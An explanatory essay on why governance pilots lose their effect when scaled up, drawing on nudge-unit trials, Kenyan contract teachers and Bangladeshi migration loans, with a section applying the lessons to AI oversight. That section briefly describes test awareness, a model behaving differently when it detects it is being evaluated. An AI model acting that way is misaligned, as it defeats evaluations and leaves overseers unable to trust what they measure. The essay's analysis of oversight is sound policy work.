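# Why governance pilots that work on a small scale often fail at full scale, and what this means for AI oversight

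## What a pilot shows and how its effect can be lost at scale

A pilot is a small or early version of a programme or rule, run partly to learn whether a larger one would work. If the result is good, the usual next step is scale-up, which means extending the programme to more people, firms or places, or turning it into a permanent institution. The effect often shrinks during scale-up and sometimes disappears. John List, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls the gap between a pilot's measured effect and the effect after scale-up a "voltage drop", a phrase he borrowed from implementation science, the study of how organisations put programmes into practice.

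The US drug-education programme D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) is a standard example. It sent police officers into classrooms, on the theory that children who rehearse resisting drugs gain a kind of immunity to temptation. Researchers in Honolulu found early on that it worked, and put the chance of a false positive at 2%. *Will It Scale?* (Omar Al-Ubaydli and List, Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) reports that the government then expanded the programme, and later studies found that it did not work. Either the Honolulu researchers made a statistical error, or they got a false positive despite the 2% chance.

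To know whether a programme had an effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. The most reliable way to find out is a randomised trial, in which they assign participants at random to the programme or to a comparison group. The two groups are then alike on average, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in outcomes to the programme. That difference is the effect size. Researchers give it in percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone got vaccinated. Test scores and symptom scales have no natural unit, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a child from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

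### Five causes of lost effect

*The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) sorts the causes into three groups: errors of statistical inference, unrepresentative participants and unrepresentative conditions. List's 2022 book, *The Voltage Effect*, lists five causes because it counts spillovers and costs separately.

- The pilot's result was a false positive. The programme never worked, and the people in it did better by luck. The car company Chrysler piloted a wellness scheme that seemed to reduce absenteeism among its employees, and three further pilots found nothing, according to the Center for Global Development's *Scaling Programs Effectively*.
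- The participants were unrepresentative. Pilots tend to include the willing, the able and the promising, a tendency known as selection into the pilot. Fortified salt reduced anaemia in studies that had sought out adolescent women, and had no effect when a later programme gave it to a broader population in India.
- The conditions or the implementers were unrepresentative. An implementer is the organisation or staff who carry a programme out, as distinct from those who designed it, and fidelity is how closely what they deliver matches what the designers tested. When the US preschool programme Head Start extended its home visits, visitors to at-risk families met more distractions and spent less time on activities with the child.
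- The programme had spillovers, effects on people outside it or of its many participants on one another. Uber riders in Seattle who received a $5 coupon took more rides in a small experiment, but when the company gave coupons to many riders at once, drivers ran short, fares and waiting times rose, and demand fell.
- Costs rose, or a scarce input ran out. California cut class sizes across the state after a successful trial in Tennessee, and had to hire so many teachers that more of them were inexperienced and not fully certified.

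If a pilot's result was a false positive, there was never an effect to lose, and repeating the trial will usually expose the mistake. The other four causes act on an effect that was real in the pilot, so a repeat under the same favourable conditions will confirm the result without showing that the effect could be lost at scale. Innovations for Poverty Action (2025) describes the common case, in which highly trained staff deliver the pilot under close supervision and ordinary public systems then take over.

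The effect measured in a pilot also depends on who is selected into it. Compliers act differently because of the programme, while always-takers would have acted that way without it. If a pilot reaches mostly compliers and its expansion reaches mainly always-takers, the effect will shrink even if every participant gets the same service. Implementers with discretion can cause this shift by directing their effort to easy cases, a danger that researchers studying migration loans in Bangladesh call delegation risk.

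The causes overlap. California could have kept the quality of its teachers by paying more, which would have raised costs. Instead it accepted weaker candidates at similar pay, which made the results worse. Al-Ubaydli and his co-authors therefore prefer to compare benefits with costs at both scales, and to count a change in either as an effect of scale. The change can also be for the better. List recounts in Behavioral Scientist's *The Five Vital Signs of a Scalable Idea* that when he and his colleagues ran a preschool near Chicago, children outside the programme improved too, apparently from playing with those in it.

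Collins (2023), in *John List's The Voltage Effect*, agrees with most of the list as advice, but points out that List, who is known for insisting on experiments, relies here on his own experience and on stories whose causes were filled in afterwards. That criticism seems right. Each cause on the list has at least one reasonably documented case behind it, but we lack a measure of how often each one is responsible, as Al-Ubaydli and his co-authors concede.

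### How much one positive trial proves

False positives are the only cause whose size can be estimated with simple arithmetic. A trial's power is the probability that it detects an effect that exists, and 80% is a common target. Its error rate is the probability that it reports an effect when there is none, which researchers usually set at 5%. The calculation also needs an estimate, from outside the trial, of how likely the idea was to work before anyone tested it.

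Suppose that one idea in ten works. Of 1,000 ideas, 100 work, and trials with 80% power detect 80 of them. The other 900 do nothing, but at a 5% error rate 45 of them get a positive result anyway. That makes 125 positive results, of which 80 are true:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%

So an official who expands a programme after one good trial has more than a one-in-three chance of expanding something useless. Passing a second, independent trial raises the probability that the programme works to about 97%, because 64 of the 80 ideas that work pass again, compared with only about two of the 45 that do not.

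The Honolulu researchers' 2% is the chance that a useless programme would produce such a result. People easily misread it as the chance that the programme is useless. With the same starting point of one in ten and the same power, an error rate of 2% makes the chance that the programme works 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.018), or 82%. That leaves almost one chance in five that it does nothing.

A positive result from a small trial is less reliable. If statistical power falls to 20%, an idea with a single positive result has only a 31% chance of working, because the trials miss most of the ideas that work and produce just as many false alarms.

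Al-Ubaydli and colleagues propose that governments wait to scale up an idea until the probability that it works is at least 95%. In The Regulatory Review's *How Can Experiments Play a Greater Role in Public Policy?*, List says that two or three independent, well-powered replications usually suffice. The number needed depends on how likely the idea was to work before testing. If only one idea in 100 works, two positive trials raise the probability to 72% and three raise it to 98%.

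All of this assumes that every trial becomes known. If five teams separately test a useless idea, the chance that at least one of them gets a positive result is 23%. If one does and the other four don't publish, readers see one success and no failures. Al-Ubaydli and his co-authors show in their model that competition between researchers makes this problem worse. A policymaker who picks the programme with the largest reported effect tends to pick the one whose effect was most overestimated, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

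### How large the loss usually is

The most complete comparison concerns nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation words a letter or presents a choice. They leave people's options and finances largely unchanged. Many governments have "nudge units" that design and test them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared all the trials run by two of the largest US units with nudge trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up of, for example, a vaccine or a savings plan by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points in the 126 government trials, which covered 23 million people.

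The units' effect was more than four fifths smaller than the academics', mostly for reasons other than scale. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest, since the academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the units mostly sent letters and emails.

The sample sizes in DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 draft of *RCTs to Scale* show the mechanism. The median treatment group in the journals had 484 people, enough to detect an effect of 6.3 points with 80% power. A trial of that size reaches the usual significance threshold only if it measures an effect of at least about 4.4 points. If the true effect were 1.4 points, every significant positive result would overstate it at least threefold. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant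 result had only about a one-in-ten chance of publication. By contrast, the median treatment group in the government trials had 10,006 people, and the units kept records of all their trials, whatever the result.

The draft had attributed the entire gap to selective publication, so the later figure of 70% leaves more room for real differences between academic and government practice. Academic involvement was not one of them, since federal trials with university researchers on the team averaged 1.0 points and city trials without any averaged 1.7. But no nudge appears in both samples, so the comparison cannot show what happened to any particular pilot when a government adopted it. It is more useful for judging what readers of journals should have expected. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the government result, the median guess was 4 points, though those who worked on nudges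 for a living guessed 1.95.

Evidence from poorer countries suggests more strongly that a programme's effect depends on who runs it. The economist Eva Vivalt assembled 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme, according to Collins in *Generalisability*. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for sample size. The World Bank's *Implementing successful small interventions at a large scale is hard* reports from the same research that larger studies also found smaller effects. Luck could explain the pattern for size, since small studies produce more extreme results by chance, but it is a much weaker explanation for the gap between government and other programmes that remains among studies of similar size. Governments may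 still choose different places and harder cases, which could contribute to that gap. A Kenyan trial is therefore particularly informative, because it compared a charity and the government as employers of the same kind of teacher.

In *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, which discusses an earlier version of the work, Vivalt reported surprisingly little sign of publication bias, particularly in randomised trials, so the main explanation for the nudge gap may not apply to development programmes. She also found that a typical result differed from the average for its type of programme and outcome by a little under 50%. Effects vary that much between studies even when nothing is scaled up, so if officials expand the pilots with the best results, some of the later disappointment is a return to the average.

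Health research comes closer to measuring the loss of effect at scale directly, because researchers often follow a preliminary study with a larger trial of the same intervention. *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* compares 47 such pairs. Some preliminary studies had features that favour a good result but are hard to sustain, such as unusually expert delivery. The effect fell by an average of 0.38 standard deviations when the larger trial dropped such a feature, and by 0.19 when it kept it. But the effect also fell by 0.24 in pairs whose preliminary study had no such feature. Favourable conditions therefore seem to explain only part of the loss. Much of the rest probably comes from luck combined with the habit of following up encouraging results.

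List (2026) makes a much bolder claim in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, writing that between 50 and 90 percent of results "will lose voltage at scale", in fields from software to medicine. He cites only his own 2022 book for this. A policy brief from the Australian National University, where List also holds a post, repeats the range as "new ANU evidence" about programmes and gives no data (*Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy 'voltage drops'*).

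The range probably comes from a two-part report by Straight Talk on Evidence (2018), a website that reviews evaluations of social programmes, because the lowest and highest figures in the report match List's range exactly. Giving Compass, a guide for donors, reproduces the figures. Of 13,000 trials at Google and Microsoft, 80 to 90 percent reportedly found no significant effect. Close to 90 percent of 90 education interventions had weak or no positive effects, as did about 75 percent of the interventions tested in job-training trials. In medicine, more definitive trials overturned 50 to 80 percent of initial positive results.

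If the figure did originate there, its meaning has since changed. Only the medical number compares an early result with a later one, and none of the four follows programmes from pilot to scale-up. For example, a new button on a search page that makes no difference in its first test had no effect to lose. The numbers are decent evidence that most new ideas fail to beat existing practice in a rigorous test, but poor evidence of how many working programmes weaken when they grow, or by how much. They are more useful for choosing the starting point in the calculation above. The education and business figures suggest that one idea in ten is not too pessimistic.

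### Whether failures are over-represented

People who run large programmes can reply that researchers go looking for failures. The sociologist Peter Rossi is best known for his "iron law", that the expected effect of any large social programme is zero. His *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987) also includes a "zinc law", that only programmes likely to fail are evaluated. A famous pilot that fails at scale also makes a more interesting paper than one that keeps working.

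Some programmes succeed at scale. The Center for Global Development calls "nothing scales" an overstatement, though its main example is a home-visiting programme for young children in Jamaica that lost more than two thirds of its effect when Colombia tried it with 700 children, and more again when Peru extended it to 70,000. *What is the 'voltage drop' when an effective health promoting intervention* reports that a Canadian programme for older adults had smaller effects on loneliness and mobility at scale but larger ones on social isolation. *Evidence-Based Mental Health at Scale* describes an online therapy benefit whose measured effect on depression and anxiety rose as the number of eligible people grew from about 260,000 to 9.6 million. That study had no randomised comparison group, so a change in who enrolled could account for the rise. Still, software is easier to supply to more people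 than good teachers are.

A programme may be worth expanding even if its effect weakens at scale. *Economies of scale of large-scale international development interventions*, a study of women's self-help groups in India, argues that research on this loss of effect often ignores falling costs. If the effect per person halves while the cost per person falls by two thirds, each rupee produces 50% more effect than it did in the pilot.

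The reply is a good objection to any claim about how often programmes fail, because nobody has drawn a random sample of scaled-up programmes. It is a weaker objection to the nudge results, which cover every randomised trial the two units ran that had a comparable outcome. Those trials show a small positive effect at almost no cost per person. Selection also works in the other direction, because programmes that do badly in a pilot are rarely scaled up and so rarely count as failures at scale.

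### AI oversight as a set of pilots

Much of current AI oversight is early, small and partly experimental. It focuses on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time of their release. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might test whether a model can find security flaws in software, or whether it breaks its instructions when doing so would earn a higher score. Like people who know that researchers are watching them, a model may behave differently if it identifies a situation as a test. This identification, correct or not, is called test awareness.

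The pilots are of three kinds. In a voluntary commitment, a company makes a public promise that no law requires it to make or keep, such as a promise to test its models for dangerous abilities. Under a testing agreement, the main form of pre-release testing, a company lets a government body examine a model before release. In an evaluation partnership, an independent evaluator tests a company's models or examines its safety practices, sometimes with staff working inside the company. None of these arrangements randomly assigns companies to a comparison group, so when a participating company behaves well, it is hard to tell whether the arrangement caused this or attracted a company that would have behaved well anyway.

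Oversight can scale up in at least five ways. It can extend to more firms, which is closest to adding schools to an education programme, and the likely difficulty is the one California had, a shortage of qualified people. It can extend to more models, so that a team that once spent weeks on a single release has to divide its time among many. The stakes can rise, and a company can accept an awkward paragraph in a report much more easily than a delay to its main product. Oversight can move from the firms that volunteered to those that declined, which makes the participants less willing. And it can last longer, through changes of staff, ownership and government, after the early enthusiasm has gone.

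An arrangement can grow in one of these senses but not the others. It can go from three volunteer firms to thirty without meeting more reluctance, or meet more reluctance by compelling just one firm that had refused. Research on social programmes mostly concerns growth in numbers, and the people in those trials seldom have much reason to hide the result. Schoolchildren in Honolulu, for example, lost nothing if D.A.R.E. didn't work. An AI company can lose a great deal from a bad evaluation, and it usually controls the evaluators' access to the model. Higher stakes or a less willing company can therefore change what the evaluators get to see before they have measured anything.

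## Contract teachers in Kenya: the same programme under a different employer

Contract teachers are extra teachers whom schools or governments hire outside the civil service, on short, renewable contracts and for much less pay. Hiring them allows smaller classes. Schools can also decline to renew a bad teacher's contract, which should remove weak teachers and give the others a reason to work hard. The low cost made the idea popular in poorer countries. *Contract Teachers* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2013) reports that in India, contract teachers rose from 6% of public-school teachers in 2003 to 30% in 2010.

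After Kenya's government abolished primary-school fees in 2003, enrolment rose by nearly 30%, and schools lost the money they had used to hire extra staff. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2015), in *School governance, teacher incentives, and pupil–teacher ratios*, put the average first-grade class in 2005 at 83 pupils. Meanwhile, a freeze on civil-service hiring had left many trained teachers waiting for jobs.

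### The earlier trials

Duflo and colleagues tested the idea in western Kenya in 2005 and 2006. A charity, International Child Support, paid for one extra first-grade teacher in each of 70 randomly chosen schools, at about a quarter of a civil servant's salary. Another 70 schools were the comparison group. Within each school, the charity assigned pupils at random to the new teacher or to the existing ones. After 19 months, the contract teachers' pupils scored 0.24 standard deviations above pupils in the comparison schools. In 34 of the schools, the charity also trained the school committee, mostly parents, to choose and supervise the teacher. The gain in those schools was 0.22 standard deviations.

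Smaller classes explain little of this. Pupils who stayed with civil-service teachers were also in much smaller classes, about 44 pupils instead of 82, but in schools without the committee training they gained only 0.04, which could easily be chance. Their teachers responded to the extra help by working less, and were 16 percentage points less likely to be in a classroom teaching than civil-service teachers in the comparison schools. Relatives of existing teachers filled about a third of the new posts. The 90-minute committee training seems to have roughly halved both problems. So even a small pilot run by a charity provoked a quiet reaction from existing staff.

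In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan and Sundararaman used a lottery to give 100 of 200 rural schools an extra contract teacher. After two years, pupils in those schools were ahead of pupils in the other 100 by 0.16 standard deviations in maths and 0.15 in language. The state government ran the programme itself, as a routine expansion of an existing policy. Governments can therefore run contract-teacher programmes that work, despite what later went wrong in Kenya.

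### The national trial

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund contract teachers nationwide. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) report on a randomised trial that served as the pilot. They chose 192 crowded government schools across all eight provinces and sorted them into groups of three similar schools. Within each group, they assigned schools at random: one got a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, one got a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, and one got no extra teacher. The ministry and World Vision used the same contracts, required the same teaching certificate and followed the same timetable, from June 2010 to October 2011.

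Test scores in World Vision's schools rose by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the comparison schools. In the ministry's schools they rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This contrast depends on adjusting for the schools' starting scores. Before the trial, average scores were about 0.15 standard deviations higher in the ministry's schools than in World Vision's. A comparison of final scores alone puts the gains at 0.15 under World Vision and 0.12 under the ministry, which is not a significant difference. Bold and colleagues looked for mistakes in the lottery and the test data, found nothing serious, and treated the imbalance as bad luck. If they are right, the adjustment is correct, because a school that starts ahead and finishes ahead by the same amount has not improved relative to the others.

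Even so, the adjusted gap of 0.16 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about −0.02 to 0.35. A second method, which compares each school with its own earlier results, gives a gap of 0.20 and an interval that just excludes zero. This is decent evidence that the ministry did worse, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, overstates the result by reporting that the government's version had no impact. The interval for the ministry's effect runs from about −0.16 to 0.20, which includes a gain as large as World Vision's.

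### Hiring, pay and monitoring

To find out why the results differed, Bold and colleagues interviewed 111 of the contract teachers after the trial and compared their answers with the change in test scores at their schools. They also used records from school visits.

| | World Vision | Ministry | Associated difference in test-score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher had post-secondary education | 2% | 20% | −0.10 |
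| Teacher was a friend or relative of a teacher or committee member | 37% | 67% | +0.06 |
| Teacher was present at an unannounced visit | 73% | 63% | +0.10 |
| School received a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% | +0.21 |
| Average delay in pay | 2.1 months | 3.0 months | −0.06 per month |
| Teacher felt that the union represented them | 15% | 38% | −0.21 |

Only the last two associations with test scores are distinguishable from zero, and only at a lenient 10% threshold.

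The ministry's recruits had more education, so at least on paper it did not hire worse teachers. More of the recruits had personal connections at the school, which may point to favouritism, but pupils of the teachers with connections did no worse.

Slow hiring was a small part of the problem. Almost the same share of schools hired a contract teacher at some point, 88% under the ministry and 86% under World Vision, but the ministry's schools had one for less time, an average of 11.6 of the 17 months compared with 13.0. If the gain is proportional to the time with a teacher, this difference would have reduced World Vision's gain of 0.18 only to 0.16.

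Late pay is a better-supported explanation. The ministry's teachers waited 0.9 months longer for their pay on average, and at 0.06 per month of delay, that would explain about 0.05 of the gap, or roughly a third. Attendance and monitoring were also better under World Vision, but the estimates of how they relate to test scores are too imprecise to support a conclusion.

### The union and the teachers' expectations

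Bold and colleagues emphasise a political explanation most. The Kenya National Union of Teachers went to court in 2009 to stop the government from hiring teachers on contract, and won, according to Education International's *How KNUT got rid of contract teachers* (2012), an account from the union side. In July 2010, a month after the pilot's teachers started work, the union agreed to withdraw the case if the government gradually made contract teachers permanent.

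The ministry then hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide in October 2010. The pilot was supposed to inform the design of this programme, but political pressure from outside the ministry led it to hire the teachers while the pilot still had a year to run. In September 2011 an estimated 200,000 teachers went on strike. Within days the government agreed to give the 18,000 contract teachers permanent jobs, as VOA's *Kenya Says Deal Reached to End Teachers Strike* (2011) reported. The researchers tested the pupils the following month.

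None of these negotiations formally covered the teachers in the trial. But a renewable contract motivates teachers only if they believe their employer might not renew it. If the ministry's teachers expected to become permanent however they taught, their contracts gave them much less reason to teach well, even though the wording was the same as in World Vision's schools. The contract teachers in western Kenya had also hoped for civil-service jobs, and 47% of them soon got one. But Duflo and colleagues found that teachers there were more likely to be hired if their pupils scored well, so the prospect of a permanent job rewarded good teaching in a way that an automatic job would not.

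There is little direct evidence about the teachers' beliefs. Duflo and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the research, report that the ministry's teachers were much more likely than World Vision's to expect automatic promotion. The 2018 article relies mainly on the question about the union. If the ministry's teachers expected special treatment, they were mistaken, since 42% of them had permanent posts after the trial, compared with 47% of World Vision's.

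Bold and colleagues write that the 0.21 difference associated with feeling represented by the union accounts almost exactly for the gap between the ministry and World Vision. That would be true only if all of the ministry's teachers and none of World Vision's had felt represented. The actual shares were 38% and 15%, so the same calculation as for late pay gives about 0.05, again a little under a third of the gap.

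In ministry schools where the contract teacher had contact with the union over the dispute, the programme's effect was 0.29 standard deviations lower than in other ministry schools. World Vision's schools showed no such difference. It is unclear whether this contact caused the difference, because it included going to union meetings, and teachers who already expected a permanent job had more reason to go.

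The second comparison is less open to confounding, because the ministry had allocated the 18,000 new teachers using enrolment figures from before the trial and so could not have been reacting to the results. At schools that had one of these teachers, the effect was 0.26 lower than at other schools under the ministry and no lower under World Vision. But this difference too is significant only at the 10% level, and the teachers at these schools were not clearly more likely to feel that the union represented them. The dispute probably did weaken the ministry's programme. Bold and colleagues use these comparisons to estimate that it explains about half of the gap, but that estimate is much less certain.

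### Capacity or politics

The trial randomly assigned schools to the ministry or World Vision, so it isolates the effect of the implementer, but it cannot show why the ministry's involvement mattered. The ministry paid teachers late and monitored them less, and it was also the union's opponent in a national dispute. Every ministry teacher in the trial worked during that dispute. The two problems may also have made each other worse, since a teacher whose pay is three months late has a good reason to turn to a union. Separating them would have required a ministry-run trial with no national reform under way.

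Andhra Pradesh comes closest to that, because its government was extending an established policy. Most of the contract teachers there also lacked the training required for a civil-service post, so they could not expect to be promoted into one. The state's success fits the political explanation, but it could also be because the state administration was better at running schools.

Some of the ministry's schools did well. The trial also varied the teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school committee received training. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations in ministry schools that combined the higher salary of $121 a month with central hiring and a trained committee. They fell by 0.25 in ministry schools with the same salary and central hiring but no training, though that fall could be due to chance. Each figure comes from only four schools, so neither is reliable alone. Still, the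 national programme paid about $135 a month and dropped the committee training, which made it most like the version that did badly. Bold and colleagues have no data on how the 18,000 teachers' pupils performed, so they could not measure how much of the effect was lost in the scale-up.

World Vision could not have run the national programme, because it worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts. The trial districts were chosen partly because World Vision had offices there. A pilot tests a programme together with its implementer, and the implementer that succeeded in this one was not available nationwide.

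The problem is likely to be common for programmes that change how staff are held to account. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues examined 31 studies of education programmes in developing countries in *Scaling Up What Works* (2013), an earlier version of their paper. Governments had a significant part in about half, but mostly in those that supplied something, such as school meals or glasses. Charities usually ran the trials that changed incentives. Such programmes may also survive a change of implementer less well than those that supply things, because a renewable contract works only if the teacher believes the employer will enforce it. Deworming pills work whoever hands them out, and Kenya's government successfully expanded a deworming programme that had begun as a charity's pilot.

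A small pilot also could not have shown how strongly the union would resist. Low-paid temporary teachers were already common in Kenya. In 2009 they made up 17% of the teachers in the schools that Bold and colleagues surveyed, and parents paid them an average of $56 a month, while civil-service teachers earned $261. According to Education International, the court case began when the government itself started recruiting on such terms. The union argued that paying fully trained teachers less for the same work was discriminatory, so the main objection to a national programme was the low pay that had made the pilot attractively cheap.

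Much the same happened again after 2021, when Kenya began hiring newly qualified teachers as lower-paid "interns". By 2026 it had 44,000 of them. The Star's *Reprieve for intern teachers as state allocates funds for permanent contracts* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal ruled the scheme discriminatory and unlawful in February 2026. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling in April, pending an appeal, but in June the government set aside money to make all the interns permanent by July 2027. In November, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) still listed making 24,000 of them permanent among the official plans.

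A few dozen teachers on cheap contracts posed little threat to anyone's pay or job security, but 18,000 might have changed the terms on which Kenya hired every future teacher. Such opposition may form only when a reform seems likely to become permanent, and by then researchers may already have reported that a small pilot succeeded.

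## Migration loans in Bangladesh: how staff chose whom to reach

No Lean Season lent poor farm workers in northern Bangladesh the money to travel for work. The programme lost most of its effect when it grew, even though its designers and borrowers wanted the same thing and no union or court case obstructed it. The leading explanation concerns which households the loan officers spent their time on.

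In the Rangpur region, farm work is scarce between planting and the main harvest in November and December, when food prices are also high. People call the worst weeks, from September to early November, *monga*, or hunger season. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than half of landless households cut meals or portions during this time. Between a third and a half already send someone, almost always a man, to work elsewhere for two or three months, often on farms with a different harvest date or as a rickshaw puller in a city. Other families cannot afford the journey, or cannot risk losing the money if the migrant finds no work.

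The programme offered such families an interest-free loan of 1,000 taka, about $12, enough for a bus fare and a few nights' lodging. Households generally qualified if they owned less than half an acre of land and had gone short of food in earlier lean seasons. Loan officers encouraged borrowers to travel but did not penalise those who stayed at home.

### The pilots

In 2008 researchers offered the money to 1,292 randomly chosen households, some as a loan and some as a grant. GiveWell (2017), an organisation that researches and recommends charities, reports that 58% of these households sent a migrant, compared with 36% of households without an offer. Loans and grants worked about equally well. Families who sent a migrant because of the offer ate roughly 500 more calories per person per day.

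A second trial in 2014 varied how many households in a village received an offer. Among households that received one, migration was 25 percentage points higher than in comparison villages when 14% of eligible households got offers, and 40 points higher when 70% did. People seemed more willing to go if their neighbours were going too, which was a good sign for a larger programme.

Mitchell and colleagues write that 5,764 households received loan offers in 2014, but GiveWell describes the money as a grant and counts 5,792 households in the entire study. If GiveWell is right, the best pilot result came from grants, whereas the programme at scale made loans. Loans and grants had similar results in 2008, which suggests that the difference matters little.

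Another trial, conducted in 2013 with 7,638 households, failed to raise migration. The researchers blamed that year's political unrest and did not publish the results. GiveWell knew about the failure and still recommended the programme, but anyone who saw only the published results would have counted two successes in two trials instead of two in three.

### The expansion

Evidence Action, a charity that tests promising programmes and expands them, took on No Lean Season and contracted RDRS Bangladesh, a microfinance organisation, to make the loans. The number of households eligible for an offer rose from about 16,000 in 2016 to 158,000 in 2017, then fell to 144,000 in 2018. The programme spread from the two pilot districts to six neighbouring ones. Researchers randomly chose which of RDRS's 110 branches would offer loans, and compared the villages those branches served with villages served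 by the others.

| Change in migration, percentage points | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilot districts | +4 | +12 |
| Six new districts | +6 | −3 |
| All districts | +6 | +6 |

Mitchell and colleagues treat only the 12 as distinguishable from zero. They found no improvement in earnings or food security in either year.

*External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the paper, gives the effect at scale as 6 points in its summary. The summary of the 2023 version gives 12, the best result in the table. The 6 is more useful to a donor who wants to know what the programme achieved. The 12 can be compared with the pilots' results in the same places, but the size of the loss depends on which pilot one chooses. Mitchell and colleagues put the 2008 effect at 18 points after adjusting for differences between households. The fall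 from 18 to 12 could be due to chance, unlike the fall from 40 in the 2014 villages with many offers. Those villages most resemble the expansion, which made an offer to every eligible household in a chosen village.

GiveWell named No Lean Season a top charity in November 2017. It withdrew the recommendation a year later, after the first results, and Evidence Action stopped raising money for the programme. In February 2019, Evidence Action heard allegations of bribery over the programme's government approval and ended its contract with its local partner. Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* explains that an outside investigation could not corroborate any bribe, but that rebuilding the programme with a new partner might have taken one to two years. Evidence Action closed the programme in June 2019, before the 2018 results were ready. GiveWell's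 *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* supports the decision but denies that the programme was "ineffective". Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* still describes the cost-effectiveness of migration subsidies as unclear.

### Delegation risk

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish compliers and always-takers from never-takers, households that send nobody even if they can get a loan. Nearly all the benefit comes from compliers, because $12 is worth little to an always-taker whose migrant would have left anyway.

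Nobody can tell whether a particular borrower is a complier, because someone who takes a loan and migrates might have migrated without it. Researchers can estimate the share of households that are compliers by comparing villages with and without loan offers. But managers cannot reward loan officers for reaching people they cannot identify, so they judge officers on the number of loans.

This does little harm if officers have time for everyone, since compliers take loans too. In the pilots, staff could follow up closely with every household. At scale, each branch had more than ten times as many eligible households and only two new officers, who had to choose where to follow up. A household that sent someone last year is the safe choice, because it will probably borrow. A household that has never sent anyone may be a complier, but if it is a never-taker, the officer has wasted a visit.

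The same thing can happen even if the officers don't calculate whom to reach. Always-takers already have plans, so they are ready sooner than compliers, who need time to find out about jobs. Mushfiq Mobarak, the Yale economist who devised the programme, says in NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* (2019) that those first in line are "the people who are going to go anyway".

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Of 100 households, 35 are always-takers, 25 are compliers and 40 are never-takers. Without the programme, 35 send a migrant. If officers reach everyone, they make 60 loans and 60 households send a migrant, so the effect is 25. Now suppose that the officers reach 80% of the always-takers but only 40% of the compliers:

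(0.80 × 35) + (0.40 × 25) = 28 + 10 = 38 loans

Every borrower migrates, and the seven always-takers whom the officers missed migrate too. That makes 45 migrants, only 10 more than without the programme. The number of loans has fallen by 37% and the effect by 60%.

The officers' manager sees that the officers made 38 loans and that every borrower travelled. The record would look the same whether the officers had reached all 35 always-takers and three compliers, for an effect of 3, or all 25 compliers and 13 always-takers, for an effect of 25. Counting loans and trips therefore doesn't measure the effect, just as counting the AI models tested doesn't show whether the tests changed a release.

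The programme's real records had this weakness. In 2017, 91% of borrowers travelled, up from 66% in the 2008 pilot, although the loans barely raised migration. In 2018, 41% of eligible households borrowed and travelled, almost the same as the 42% in 2008. Mitchell and colleagues point out that staff with only these records would have concluded that the programme was working as well as ever. VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), written by two of the programme's backers, projected that the programme would "directly impact over 40,000 households" that year. That was roughly the number of loans planned, and most of those households would probably have sent someone without a loan.

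### The evidence from 2017

The case for delegation risk is strongest for 2017, because planners underestimated how many households were eligible. Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) explain in *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* that planners expected 72,000 eligible households and aimed to make about 40,000 loans. That was enough for 56% of households, covering the third who would travel anyway and the 22% whom a loan would persuade. The officers then found more than 150,000 eligible households, but local regulations kept the target unchanged.

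The programme now had loans for only 27% of eligible households. More households than that would have travelled without the programme, so officers could have met the target by lending only to them. Most officers hit their individual targets almost exactly, and The Economist's *Why an anti-poverty programme in Bangladesh failed* puts the usual target at 450 migrants. RDRS's records imply that about 25,000 households accepted a loan but never received one. Unlike in the earlier trials, past migrants were also over-represented among the borrowers.

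In 2018 the programme dropped the targets and told officers to look for people who would not otherwise travel. The number of loans more than doubled, to nearly 90,000. The effect rose from 4 points to 12 in the pilot districts, as the theory predicts, but fell in the new districts, and the overall effect stayed at 6. So the limit on loans was not the only problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that officers still had a weaker form of the old incentive, because those who made few loans were unlikely to keep their jobs.

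### Who remembered an offer

For 2018, Mitchell and colleagues use a survey that asked households after the season whether they had been offered a loan. In the villages where every eligible household should have received an offer, only 51% remembered one. Forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because in nearly all of these villages more people remembered that loans were available than remembered an offer to their own household. Households that had sent a migrant the year before were about 15 percentage points more likely to remember an offer.

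Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that officers concentrated on always-takers. But a man planning a trip is also more likely to remember that someone offered to pay his bus fare. Officers began the season with a meeting in each village, then went door to door to inform those who missed it, so many people who didn't remember an offer may have heard about the loans once and lost interest.

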